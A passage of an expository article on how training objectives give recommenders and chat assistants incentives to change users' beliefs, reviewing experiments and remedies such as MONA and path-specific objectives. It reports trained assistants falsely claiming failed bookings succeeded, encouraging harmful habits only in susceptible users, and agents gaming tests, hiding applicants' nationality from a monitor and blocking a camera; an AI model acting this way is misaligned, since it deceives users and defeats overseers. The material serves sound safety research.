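The penalty also applies to welcome changes, and Ashton and Franklin objected to purely causal remedies for the same reason. The objective combines three standards. Carroll and colleagues later found, in their 2024 paper about Bob and the conspiracy content, that each could go wrong when used alone. They acknowledge that they designed the simulation to reward manipulation, and that real people's preferences may change in more complicated ways than it allows.

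Some later models give users more control. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who intentionally ignore some recommendations so that their preferences don't drift too far. Under certain conditions, they prefer this to accepting recommendations at a fixed rate, even though they consume less content. Ignoring recommendations would presumably reduce the reward that a recommender like Kasirzadeh and Evans's gets from polarising users, but it only works as a defence if people notice that their preferences are drifting.

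### What real feeds maximise

Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that recommenders had traditionally aimed to satisfy users' current desires, but that optimising for long-term engagement, typically through reinforcement learning, was becoming more common. They named YouTube and Meta among the leaders in applying reinforcement learning to recommendation and reported significant gains in performance. Kasirzadeh and Evans also write that Facebook has begun to integrate such recommenders.

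These descriptions come from researchers writing several years ago, not from companies describing a current feed. They also don't show how far into the future any particular feed is optimized, since a company could use reinforcement learning with a discount factor close to 0 or close to 1.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker et al., 2026) reports that platforms choose posts largely by predicting views, clicks, watch time and other engagement. A company that predicts the response to each post, which seems like a short-horizon objective, might still choose between versions of its feed by their effect on monthly use. Outsiders who don't know both the training objective and the selection process can't be sure which variables to draw as utility nodes.

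Experiments on real users can help, but they need careful interpretation. A feed may change people's opinions without gaining clicks from the change. Even if it does gain clicks, those clicks may not be why training or the company selected that feed.

### Changed opinions on X

The clearest recent evidence of changed opinions comes from Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, they paid active X users in the United States to use either the algorithmic feed or the chronological one, assigned at random. The experiment lasted about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. About three-quarters had been using the algorithmic feed before the experiment.

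The table shows the effect of switching feeds, compared with similar users who stayed where they were:

| Outcome | Chronological to algorithmic | Algorithmic to chronological |
|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 points | −1.6 points |
| Shares Republican policy priorities | +4.7 points | +0.9 points |
| Calls the investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 points |
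| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 points | −0.8 points |
| Follows conservative accounts | +3.7 points | +0.2 points |

In the table, all the effects of switching to the algorithm are statistically significant, but none of the effects of switching away are. On a combined index of political attitudes, people who switched to the algorithm moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Gauthier and colleagues found no significant change in party identification or in affective polarisation (the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one). A summary from the University of St.Gallen suggests that opinions about current issues may shift faster than political identities.

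The difference between the two columns is probably related to the accounts people follow. The algorithm promotes conservative posts, and users who saw them began to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after leaving the algorithmic feed. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) similarly argues that temporarily changing someone's feed, as other experiments did, doesn't undo the effect of past recommendations on whom they follow. People already using the chronological feed at the start may also have been unusual, since the algorithmic feed was the default.

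In several large experiments on Facebook and Instagram, researchers reduced reshared posts, showed fewer like-minded sources or brought back chronological feeds. According to Stray and colleagues' summary, these changes had no effect on polarisation or various other political attitudes. This is good evidence that switching such features off for a few months does little to change those attitudes, but the features could still have changed people when they first encountered them.

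### Whether changed opinions bring more engagement

In the X experiment, engagement rose by 0.14 standard deviations among people who switched to the algorithm, so their opinions and their engagement changed together. But the algorithm also gave them different posts, which they might have found more engaging even if their opinions had stayed the same. To isolate the effect of the change in opinions, we would need to know how much they would have used the algorithmic feed with the opinions they would have had on the chronological one. This is the nested counterfactual from the definition of an instrumental control incentive, and nobody can observe it directly.

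When people switched from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one, their opinions barely moved and their engagement fell by only 0.06 standard deviations, which wasn't significant at the 5% level. This might be because lasting changes in opinion kept them engaged, but it might equally be because the accounts they had already followed made the chronological feed more interesting. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulated the same switch and found that a chronological feed increased engagement in about a third of the months studied, so the algorithm's advantage may also vary over time.

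Stray and colleagues used a browser extension to change social media feeds in ways that might reduce polarisation. Their experiment included 9,386 people using Facebook, Reddit and X and ran for six months around the 2024 US presidential election. Some participants kept their normal feeds, and the others got one of five alternatives. One alternative moved constructive posts up and toxic posts down, and another added news from politically diverse sources.

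Taken together, the alternatives reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. People spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. If hostility between parties were a major source of engagement, we might expect time spent to fall on all three platforms. Stray and colleagues conclude that we can't assume every platform already has the best available trade-off between engagement and social benefit.

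We can't tell from the experiment how a change in polarisation by itself affects engagement, because the extension changed the posts people saw as well as how polarised they were. Everyone in a treatment group had altered feeds on all three sites, so we can't link the fall in polarisation to the use of any one platform. The extension worked only on desktop computers, and people may have spent much more time on their phones. Still, the result for X is evidence against the view that a less polarising feed must lose engagement.

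The added news reduced polarisation by 0.044 standard deviations. This is in tension with the simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans, in which posts from the other side always strengthen users' existing leanings. They based that rule on research that includes a 2018 experiment where exposure to opposing views increased polarisation. The comparison is imperfect because the simulated users saw a stream of opposing posts rather than diverse news, and the simulation tracked their clicking habits rather than their feelings about parties. Still, the reaction that makes the simulated recommender's strategy work may be less common than Kasirzadeh and Evans assume.

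### Whether training selects for the change

Even if we knew that X's algorithm made users more conservative and that this made them click more, the algorithm might promote conservative posts only because they get more clicks straight away. The change in opinion would then be a side effect that also increased clicks. The company's owners might also have wanted to promote such posts for other reasons. Gauthier and colleagues note an earlier finding that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016, under different owners.

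Audits can show which posts an algorithm promotes. In *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025), researchers used automated accounts to collect the first 50 tweets from the algorithmic and chronological feeds twice a day during November 2022. But automated accounts have no opinions to change, so this method can't detect whether a feed gains from changing users' opinions.

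A stronger sign of selection would be a recommender that gave up clicks now to change the user and gain more clicks later, as in the polarisation simulation. But a recommender might also give up clicks to learn what a user likes. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) shows how much a real system can gain from such learning. A short-video platform wanted people to sleep more, so between 1 and 5 a.m. it boosted videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to bed. In a randomised experiment, the campaign raised late-night use by 14.75% and total use by 2.18% during the week it ran, and use stayed higher for weeks afterwards.

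According to Luo and colleagues, the recommender had underestimated some users' interest in celebrities. Because it rarely showed them celebrity videos, it had little data that could correct the estimate. The campaign produced that data, which led the recommender to show these users more celebrity videos. This is evidence that a deployed recommender changed its policy because of how people reacted to what it showed them, and that the new policy raised engagement.

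On this account, the system discovered a taste people already had. Luo and colleagues support this with evidence about which users responded and how their feeds changed afterwards. But if the videos had created the taste, the recommender could have learned from the resulting clicks in much the same way, and it can benefit in either case without distinguishing between them.

To look for the difference, a platform could train a myopic and a long-horizon recommender on the same data and compare what they show to users whose tastes are well known, since there is little left to learn about these users. If the long-horizon version still gave up immediate clicks to show them certain posts, and a randomised trial found that those posts changed their opinions in ways that brought more clicks later, this would be much better evidence that training had selected the posts for their influence.

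## Evidence from conversational assistants

Developers can train a conversational assistant on user ratings, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks on its replies. In a causal influence diagram of this training, the decision is the reply. The assistant observes the user's message and perhaps a profile from earlier conversations. The reply affects the user's beliefs and mood, these affect the rating, and the rating determines the reward. Another arrow runs directly from the reply to the rating, because people also judge a reply by its contents. Since a path runs from the reply to the reward through the user's beliefs and mood, the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on both.

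Suppose an assistant tries to book a flight and the booking system returns an error. A user who learns about the error will likely give a thumbs-down, while one who believes the flight is booked will likely give a thumbs-up. If the assistant falsely reports success, it gets a good rating because of what the user believes. If the user had instead believed what an honest report would have led them to believe, the same false report would have earned a bad rating. The user rates the reply immediately, so the incentive exists even with the shortest training horizon.

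### Who gives the rating

Many developers pay annotators to score or compare replies, often from conversations the annotators took no part in. The path from reply to reward then runs through the annotator's beliefs, and nothing in a later user's mind affects the reward. The assistant may still mislead users after training, because it will tend to give them the kinds of reply that annotators rated highly.

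Developers also use ratings to train a reward model, a program that predicts how a person would rate a reply, and then train the assistant on its predictions. Nobody reads the replies at this stage, so no path runs through anyone's beliefs. But if the reward model has learned that raters like flattery, it will still reward the assistant for it. This resembles the earlier Q-learning example, in which a narrow diagram classified a useful influence as a side effect. If the developer keeps collecting ratings of new replies and updating the reward model, we can treat the whole repeated process as the agent, and the path through raters' beliefs returns.

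| Source of the reward | Whose beliefs are on the path? | What the assistant can adapt its replies to |
|---|---|---|
| Users | The user's | The individual user |
| Paid annotators | The annotator's | What works on annotators in general |
| Fixed reward model | Nobody's | Whatever the program scores highly |

The last column matters because some people are easier to influence than others. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that users describe a harmful plan and the assistant can give honest advice or encouragement. The table shows the share of users who respond with a thumbs-up:

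| | Honest advice | Encouragement |
|---|---|---|
| Most users | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Susceptible users | 0.30 | 0.90 |

If the assistant can't tell susceptible users from the others, its best policy is to give everyone honest advice unless more than about 45% of users are susceptible. If it can, its best policy is to encourage the susceptible users, however few they are. When they make up 2% of users, this raises the average rating only from 0.790 to 0.802, so a developer watching the average would hardly notice.

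### Training on simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training would produce such a policy. The experiment started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its developer had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and supplied the ratings. In each round, the assistant talked to a sample of simulated users. Training then made replies from the highest-rated conversations more likely and replies from the lowest-rated ones less likely. The next round used the updated assistant. The training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, needs only examples labelled good or bad, so it suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down data.

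The experiment had four settings:

| Setting | What earned high ratings | What the assistant learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like conversations | Supporting a harmful habit the user wanted to continue | To encourage habits such as drug use, theft and violence |
| Bookings that fail | Not mentioning the error | To claim success, cast doubt on the trip or carry on as though it hadn't tried to book |
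| Advice on a risky choice | The user making the choice and enjoying the result | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead |
| Political questions | Agreeing with the user | To agree strongly even with extreme views |

The original model rarely did any of this, though it sometimes gave bad advice on risky choices and often agreed with users' political views. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as it continued. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

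The settings differ in how well they illustrate an instrumental control incentive. In the booking setting, the user's false belief is clearly a means to a good rating. In the advice setting, the user's decision is also a means to a good rating, but only because the researchers made harmful choices lead to good experiences, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. In the other two settings, users already wanted encouragement or agreement, so the assistant could earn their approval by providing it, much as a feed can earn clicks by matching posts to users' existing opinions.

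Williams and colleagues call these behaviours "feedback gaming" rather than using the established term "feedback tampering", because that term suggests deeper and more lasting changes, such as changes in what users value. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training on ratings can produce lies and harmful encouragement, but it provides little evidence about whether it changes users' preferences.

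The conversations were also short, with only one or two assistant messages counting towards the reward. When the researchers tried up to ten, training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly. They attribute this to weaknesses in their training method, and expect longer horizons to make manipulation more effective as methods improve.

### Harming only the susceptible users

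In the therapy setting, not every user would realistically reward the assistant for encouraging a harmful habit, so Williams and colleagues divided the users into two groups. Susceptible users had profiles that described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and they rated harmful encouragement highly. The others had profiles that described them as independent, and they rewarded sound advice.

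Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the assistant learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In one comparison, the same model treated two users differently when they described nearly identical problems but had different character traits. The assistant also learned to target susceptible users when their profiles didn't label them as gullible but contained other cues.

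This is what we would expect from the made-up figures above, since the best policy treats each group separately. Personal information can therefore also make training on user ratings riskier than training on annotators' ratings. An assistant usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its reply, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators on average. The exception is when annotators hold the conversations themselves and reveal something about who they are.

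Standard tests largely missed the harmful behaviour. The trained models often scored about the same as the original model on benchmarks for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxic language. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the differences disappeared entirely. General benchmarks presumably contain few of the cues that trigger the behaviour. A developer could look for it in the training conversations, but an outside tester usually doesn't have access to them.

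### What the safeguards changed

Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. This did little to prevent harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when safety examples made up 75% of the data. But it improved the models' benchmark scores, so it could make a harmful assistant look safer.

They also used GPT-4o-mini, another language model, to filter out harmful conversations before training. This often helped, though none of the four versions they tried was clearly the best. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most of the openly harmful conversations, but the assistant still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. In the booking and advice settings, the filter often failed to detect the harm.

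The booking setting also shows that a safeguard can replace one form of manipulation with another. With filtering, the assistant stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather. The filter blocked one way of avoiding a bad rating, but the reward still depended on the user's state of mind, so the assistant learned another way. The new behaviour seems worse in one respect, because travellers will eventually notice a missing booking but may never realise that the assistant put them off a trip.

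The researchers also asked a trained model to write out its reasoning before replying. The model nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation, and it often expressed a willingness to deceive users, supposedly for their own benefit. The training hadn't involved written reasoning, so the researchers suggest that rewarding the replies also changed how the model justified them. These justifications may not be evidence of intent, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its answer.

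All the users were simulated, and their ratings came from language models prompted to respond in certain ways. We therefore don't know how many real people would reward an assistant for encouraging an addiction, though the result at 2% suggests that even a small share could be a problem. Williams and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback taught language models to convince human evaluators that wrong answers were right.

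### The GPT-4o update

A related example came a few months later from GPT-4o, a model that many people used through ChatGPT. OpenAI updated the model on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become too sycophantic. As well as flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI considered these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong. But it believed that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User feedback can also favour more agreeable replies, and OpenAI thought this had probably made the problem worse.

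OpenAI's decision to release the update also relied on users' reactions. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model, and it did well on the company's standard tests. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and the company released the update. Choosing a model because trial users like it is another outer loop of the kind that can lengthen a recommender's horizon. Such selection could favour an ingratiating model even if the training reward didn't.

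This episode makes it more plausible that ratings from real users push assistants towards flattery. But OpenAI had changed several things at once, so its explanation doesn't establish how much the new reward contributed. It also doesn't establish why people preferred the agreeable replies. They may have liked the replies themselves, or the replies may have put them in a better mood. Users' mood would be a means to reward only in the second case.

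### How people respond to manipulative replies

Ratings reward manipulation only if manipulative replies influence people and people then rate those replies more highly. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) studied people's preferences by showing 34 participants eleven pairs of replies, each with one manipulative and one neutral reply. Participants readily noticed intrusions on privacy and signs of a commercial agenda, but often missed flattery or accepted it as normal for a chatbot.

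Most participants rejected replies that they recognised as deceptive, but some accepted or even preferred such replies when they found them comforting, convenient or entertaining. The sample is too small to show how common this preference is, and choosing between two replies in an interview differs from rating one during a conversation. Still, the results suggest that the two groups in the simulated experiment have some counterpart among real people.

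*The Hidden Puppet Master* measured changes in belief. Its 1,035 participants from the United States and the United Kingdom each chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing. They rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100, talked to GPT-4o for five to ten exchanges, and rated the statement again. The researchers told most versions of the assistant to pursue a hidden aim and gave them manipulative tactics. Some aims were harmful, such as encouraging dependence on the assistant, and others were meant to benefit the user. Two control versions had no hidden aim.

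Beliefs moved by an average of nearly 16 points. That average counts movement in either direction and includes people who talked to the control versions, so it doesn't measure the effect of manipulation. More relevantly, harmful aims roughly doubled the odds that people would move towards the harmful belief. A smaller replication with Gemini 2.5 Flash found almost the same average movement. Participants gave their second rating straight after the conversation, so the changes may not have lasted.

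The study also tested whether existing automatic detectors of manipulation could predict how much a person's beliefs would change. Their scores were almost unrelated to the change, with a correlation of 0.14 for the best detector. A developer therefore can't assume that a filter for manipulative language will remove the replies that influence people most. Asking GPT-4o to predict the change directly worked better, with a correlation of 0.46, but its typical error was still about 14 points.

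These results support the arrow from replies to beliefs. They don't show that an assistant would learn to change beliefs by itself, because the researchers instructed it to do so. They also don't measure the arrow from beliefs to ratings.

A later experiment suggests that both arrows depend on what users know. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people seek advice from an assistant given a harmful hidden aim. For some participants, the chat window identified and explained manipulative tactics as the assistant used them, along with the aims they might serve. These participants' beliefs moved 78% less towards the assistant's aim. They also considered the assistant less ethical and reliable, and its advice more biased.

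If people gave their ratings after seeing such explanations, manipulation might lower an assistant's reward. But the researchers had chosen the hidden aim, so they knew what the explanations needed to reveal. An assistant that learned to manipulate people through training might have no stated aim to disclose, and its tactics might not match a list written in advance.

### Incentives in a prompt

Many evaluations place an incentive in a model's instructions and check whether its behaviour changes. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) tested six models on six tasks over 13,590 runs. It varied how strongly the instructions discouraged or permitted manipulation, how much the model supposedly stood to gain from success, and how difficult the task was.

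In the bargaining task, two agents divide 100 tokens in proportion to how much each claims to value them. An agent with a true value of 1 facing an honest agent with a value of 100 would get about 1 token, but by claiming 100 it would get 50. The researchers set the expected penalty for a false claim at 0, 80 or 250. At 250, lying could never leave an agent better off on average. Five of the six models then almost stopped lying, while Llama 3.3 70B barely changed its behaviour.

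The other tasks stated the incentive as a goal or a measure of performance. The table shows the average size of its effect, ignoring direction:

| Task | Incentive | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | Penalty for a false claim | 0.250 |
| Choosing a candidate on a committee | Points if the model's candidate does well | 0.181 |
| Sorting a user's email | Evaluation based on keeping the user focused | 0.079 |
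| Sharing resources in a village | Bonus for keeping tokens | 0.054 |
| Debating | Points for persuading jurors | 0.014 |
| Selling a product | Points for each sale | 0.010 |

Zaman and colleagues conclude that stating an incentive has little effect unless the incentive is part of the task's structure. Telling a salesperson that sales matter adds little because selling is already the job, but a large penalty changes which claim is best to make. They group the committee task with bargaining because it has a winner and a loser.

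The distinction is less clear than the researchers suggest. The incentive in the committee task was also only a sentence about earning points, and nothing in the reward changed between versions. In the email task, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4 had effects of about 0.2, similar to the average in the committee task, while the other four models had effects below 0.05. The researchers also warn that effect sizes aren't directly comparable across tasks. The results show that a stated incentive doesn't reliably change behaviour, but they don't show that it never does.

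Even the bargaining penalty reached the models only as text. They had to read it, work out its consequences and act on them, and they gained or lost nothing. An incentive in the training objective, by contrast, can affect a model without being described to it. Training changes the model's parameters so that the kinds of reply that earned high ratings become more likely. The model can then keep giving these replies even if its instructions never mention ratings.

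A model that ignores the words "user satisfaction is your main metric" could still have learned manipulative habits from training on user satisfaction. To test for this, a researcher would have to compare models trained on different rewards, or the same model before and after training, as in the experiments with simulated users.

Zaman and colleagues also found that a model's behaviour in one task barely predicted its behaviour in another. They ranked the models by amount of manipulation in each of the first five tasks, and the rankings' average correlation was only 0.055. The model that manipulated most in the debates manipulated least in sales. An assistant that passes one manipulation test could therefore fail in a different setting. The targets in these tests were other models or scripted characters, so the results don't show how much any of the models would influence a person.

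### Training on one step at a time

An assistant that remembers its users could also influence them over several conversations. Suppose it tells a user on Monday that their friends don't understand them, and the user, now lonelier, gives it higher ratings for the rest of the week. Ordinary reinforcement learning with a long horizon would credit Monday's reply with the later ratings.

The MONA method, whose name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", is designed to prevent this. It trains each action only on its own reward, which has two parts:

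$$r_{\text{MONA}} = r^I + r^A.$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing the action's results. Monday's remark would earn credit only if the overseer thought it was a good idea, regardless of the user's ratings later in the week.

*MONA* compares this method with ordinary reinforcement learning in three experiments, using the same rewards for both. Each experiment gives the agent a chance to set up a later reward that it shouldn't get, but none involves influencing a user.

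In the first experiment, a language model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. It is rewarded for writing correct tests and for passing them. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests that were easy to pass. It got a high reward, but its programs did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. The model trained with MONA got a lower reward but wrote better programs.

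In another experiment, a language model summarises a loan application and then decides from the summary whether to approve it. The applicant's nationality perfectly predicts the correct decision, but a monitor penalises any mention of it. The ordinary model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. For example, it described the same finances more negatively when the applicant was English than when they were Welsh. Changing only the stated nationality made its decisions much less accurate. The MONA model's decisions didn't depend on nationality, and they were about as accurate as possible without it.

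In the third experiment, an agent in a small grid should push one block into a hole. A camera ends the task when it detects a block going in. With a long enough horizon, the agent learned to obstruct the camera with one block so that it could score twice. The MONA agent scored once, as intended. At horizons between these two, a longer horizon made the agent more likely to obstruct the camera, but it also helped the agent complete the task when the overseer's estimates were poor.

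The benefit depends on approval not being based on outcomes. In one version of the loan experiment, the researchers replaced the overseer's judgement with the result of passing each summary to a fixed decision-making model. The agent again learned to hide nationality in its summaries, because the fixed model responded to their tone. For an assistant, basing approval on users' satisfaction a week later could bring back the incentive to make them lonely.

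The main drawback of MONA is lower performance. A MONA agent learns only plans whose steps look good to the overseer in advance, so it misses good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. The paper gives the example of a move that the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which experts first thought was a mistake but later considered brilliant. The researchers don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they think developers can still detect and correct most unwanted behaviour. They developed it for much more capable systems whose plans people might not be able to evaluate.

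MONA also leaves an agent with an incentive to influence its overseer. The overseer's approval is part of the reward for the current action, so the agent can gain by making a bad action look good. If users act as the overseers of a chatbot, it still has an incentive to influence their current beliefs and mood. If experts review its replies instead, the incentive is to influence the experts' beliefs.

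For the same reason, MONA can't prevent sycophancy within a single reply. The simulated assistants that lied about bookings needed only one message to earn a good rating. If a developer treats a whole conversation as one step, the assistant can also still manipulate the user during that conversation. The researchers recommend making each step no larger than the overseer can judge accurately.

As a remedy for sycophancy, Liang and colleagues proposed in 2025 that people rate an assistant's reply after seeing a simulation of its consequences. A traveller who learned that there was no booking would no longer reward the assistant for claiming there was one. But feedback based on outcomes can also reward an assistant for influencing what happens later, including how the user feels when giving the rating. The MONA paper therefore favours keeping outcomes out of the approval and using other methods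 to help overseers recognise bad replies.

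## Objectives that give no credit for changing the user

A platform can keep a long training horizon and still stop rewarding its recommender for changing opinions. For the click-scored recommender, *Agent Incentives* proposes rewarding predicted clicks instead of real ones. The platform trains a separate model of the user's preferences and uses it to predict how many clicks each choice of posts would get.

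In the new diagram, the utility node is predicted clicks, with arrows running to it from the posts and from the model of the user's original opinions. Posts still affect the user's influenced opinions, but no arrow runs from those opinions to the utility node, so by the path test the recommender has no instrumental control incentive on them. It keeps its incentive on predicted clicks, and so still has an incentive to find posts that suit the user. *MONA* cuts paths through later states of every kind, while this redesign cuts only those through opinions.

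### Cats and pandas

Koen Holtman, a researcher who has designed similar agents, illustrates the effect with a site that suggests five posts, one at a time. A user who doesn't click on a suggestion leaves the site. Users click on a cat post with probability 0.5. They click on the first panda post with probability 0.4, but anyone who does becomes so fond of pandas that they click on every panda post after it.

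Five cat posts get 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625 + 0.03125 clicks on average, or about 0.97. Five panda posts get all five clicks with probability 0.4 and none otherwise, for an average of 2. If the user's opinion of pandas never changed, each panda post would have a 0.4 chance of a click, and the average would be only 0.66:

| Posts | Real clicks | Clicks predicted from original opinions |
|---|---|---|
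| Five about cats | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Five about pandas | 2.00 | 0.66 |

An agent scored on real clicks shows pandas, and the redesigned agent shows cats. With the redesign, the site loses about half its clicks, the ones it had gained by changing its users. The redesigned agent still caters to existing tastes, so it would show pandas to a user who arrived liking them.

The redesigned agent can still turn users into panda fans. If new users clicked on panda posts with probability 0.6, the agent would choose panda posts because of that probability alone, and users would become fond of pandas as a side effect.

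### Predicting what an unchanged user would click

*Agent Incentives* warns that the redesign depends on predicting what the original user would click, without including the effect of earlier posts on the user's opinions. It suggests training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if shown on its own. This works in Holtman's example, because a panda post shown alone gets 0.4 clicks.

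Carey and colleagues suggested in 2020 that the model could treat posts as independent, or learn from users who had each seen only one post. Holtman replies that posts aren't independent in practice, and that using one post per user would leave the platform with much less data, which might make its recommendations worse. A platform also has to infer a user's original opinions from clicks, often by grouping similar users together, and its earlier recommendations may already have influenced those clicks.

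Training on single posts can't remove an influence that happens before the first click, even if the data are perfect. In the original example, a political post agitates the user immediately and gets 0.80 clicks, while an apolitical post gets 0.50. A model trained on posts shown individually would learn these figures, and the redesigned recommender would keep agitating everyone. To avoid this, the model would need to predict the 0.40 clicks that a political post would get from a user who stayed calm.

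The platform must also decide when to update its model of the user. Without updates, it may keep serving interests that the user has outgrown, but an updated model will include any changes that the feed has caused in the meantime. Carroll and colleagues point out in their 2024 paper that retraining may also fail to free someone from a bad starting point, because a person whom the system has kept in one state of mind may say again that they want to stay there.

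### Delicate states

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) turns the redesign into a general method. It divides the agent's environment into a robust part, which the agent may use as a means, and a delicate part, which it should not. A state is delicate if it is both "subtle" (hard to specify a reward for) and "manipulable" (an agent can easily do harm by deliberately influencing it).

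They give five reasons why a state might be subtle:

- There may be no ethical ranking of its values, or it may be wrong to write one down, as with users' political views.
- A ranking may exist, but the designers may be unable to describe it reliably.
- The designers may be unable to enforce the reward. For example, an agent that can alter its own reward function can also remove the penalty for altering it.
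- The law may forbid the reward, as it might if an agent could profit by moving the market price of an asset.
- The designers may want to keep roles separate, much as judges apply the law without considering the political consequences.

Farquhar and colleagues want the agent to have no reason to move users' opinions or to hold them still. A penalty on preference shifts, by contrast, gives the agent a reason to keep opinions near some reference point.

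### The objective

Suppose *Z* is the delicate state, *a* is an action the agent is considering, and $\bar{a}$ is a default action that the designers have chosen. The path-specific objective scores *a* by

$$E[U_{a,\,Z_{\bar{a}}}].$$

This is the expected utility if the agent takes action *a* but the delicate state develops as it would have under the default action. The definition of an instrumental control incentive uses the same kind of nested counterfactual to test whether the incentive is present. Because the path-specific objective scores the agent on this counterfactual, the agent's real influence on the delicate state can no longer affect what it is maximising.

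Farquhar and colleagues derive the score from Pearl's path-specific effects, which measure how much one variable changes another only along chosen routes. Subtracting the utility of the default action from the score gives the effect of *a* along the routes that avoid the delicate state. In the click example, with apolitical posts as the default, this effect is the natural direct effect of −0.10 from the second section.

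When a system makes several decisions, its designers have to cut more than the arrows from actions to the delicate state. A post might lead someone to follow a new account, which might change their opinions a week later. If the list of followed accounts is part of the robust state, cutting only the arrow from posts to opinions would leave this path in place. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also cut the arrows from the robust state to the later delicate state. No path then runs from the current action to the delicate state at any later time, so the path test rules out the incentive.

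Training an agent this way takes five steps:

1. Draw a causal diagram and decide which variables are delicate.
2. Predict how the delicate variables would develop under the default.
3. Simulate each possible action, followed by what the agent currently expects to do later, with the delicate variables set to the predicted values.
4. Add up the rewards in the simulation, and train the agent to choose the action with the highest total.
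5. Let the agent act in the real environment, observe what happened, and start again from there.

The simulation matters because experiments generally can't reveal these scores when there is more than one time step. The accounts a user follows affect later clicks both directly and by changing the user's opinions, and only the direct effect should count. To isolate it, an experimenter would need the same user's clicks to respond to the new account while their opinions developed as if they had not followed it. A programmer can arrange this in a simulation, but the resulting scores are only as accurate as the model of the users.

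### Choosing a baseline

The designers can predict the delicate state in several ways. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three:

| Baseline | Opinions used in the score | When it is suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | Those the user would develop if a trusted policy chose the posts | The designers can simulate the whole system well |
| State baseline | Those given by a simple rule for how opinions tend to develop | The designers know how opinions usually change |
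| Fixed state | Those the user has now | The designers can record opinions and expect little change |

They prefer the policy baseline in principle and treat the other two as approximations. Whichever baseline the designers use, the predicted opinions must not depend, even indirectly, on the action under consideration, because that dependence would restore the path.

Any of these baselines removes the formal incentive, but they can lead to very different behaviour. In the original click example, where political posts agitate everyone and apolitical posts leave everyone calm, the expected scores are:

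| | Real clicks | Default is apolitical posts | Default is random posts | Default is political posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apolitical post | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Political post | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Choice | Political | Apolitical | Political | Political |

With apolitical posts as the default, the score is calculated for a calm user, and the platform switches from political to apolitical posts. Its real clicks fall from 0.80 to 0.50. With random posts as the default, the score is calculated as if half the users were agitated. Political posts then score higher again, and they agitate everyone. In general, the platform switches to apolitical posts only if the default would leave fewer than a third of users agitated.

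So a designer who finds no path through opinion in the new diagram still has to check what the agent does. The political default is an obviously poor choice, but random posts might seem neutral. Carroll and colleagues used them in 2022 as a stand-in for no steering.

Several methods from earlier sections are versions of this objective. Farquhar and colleagues classify the separate user model as a fixed-state baseline, with the user's opinions as the delicate state. The agent that evaluates the future with its current reward function also uses a fixed-state baseline, but its delicate state is the reward function. The counterfactual agent, which uses what the user would have said under a safe policy, has a policy baseline. Context swapping resembles a policy baseline too, but it only weakens the incentive, because an agent can return to an environment it has changed and be affected by its earlier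 influence.

### Testing the objective in simulations

Farquhar and colleagues first tested the objective on an agent that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The agent earns 1 point for taking the long way round and 10 for taking a short path along a river, but a person is standing on the short path. The agent can push the person into the river, which earns nothing in itself, and then take the short path.

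The person's position is the delicate state, and the score always treats the person as standing where they are now. In that imagined situation the short path stays blocked after a push, so pushing gains nothing:

| Agent | Behaviour | Average reward | Average reward with a penalty of 11 for pushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Pushes the person, then takes the short path | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long way | 1 | 1 |
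| Path-specific, with some random actions | Usually takes the long way, but takes the short path if the person is already in the river | 1.43 | 0.9 |

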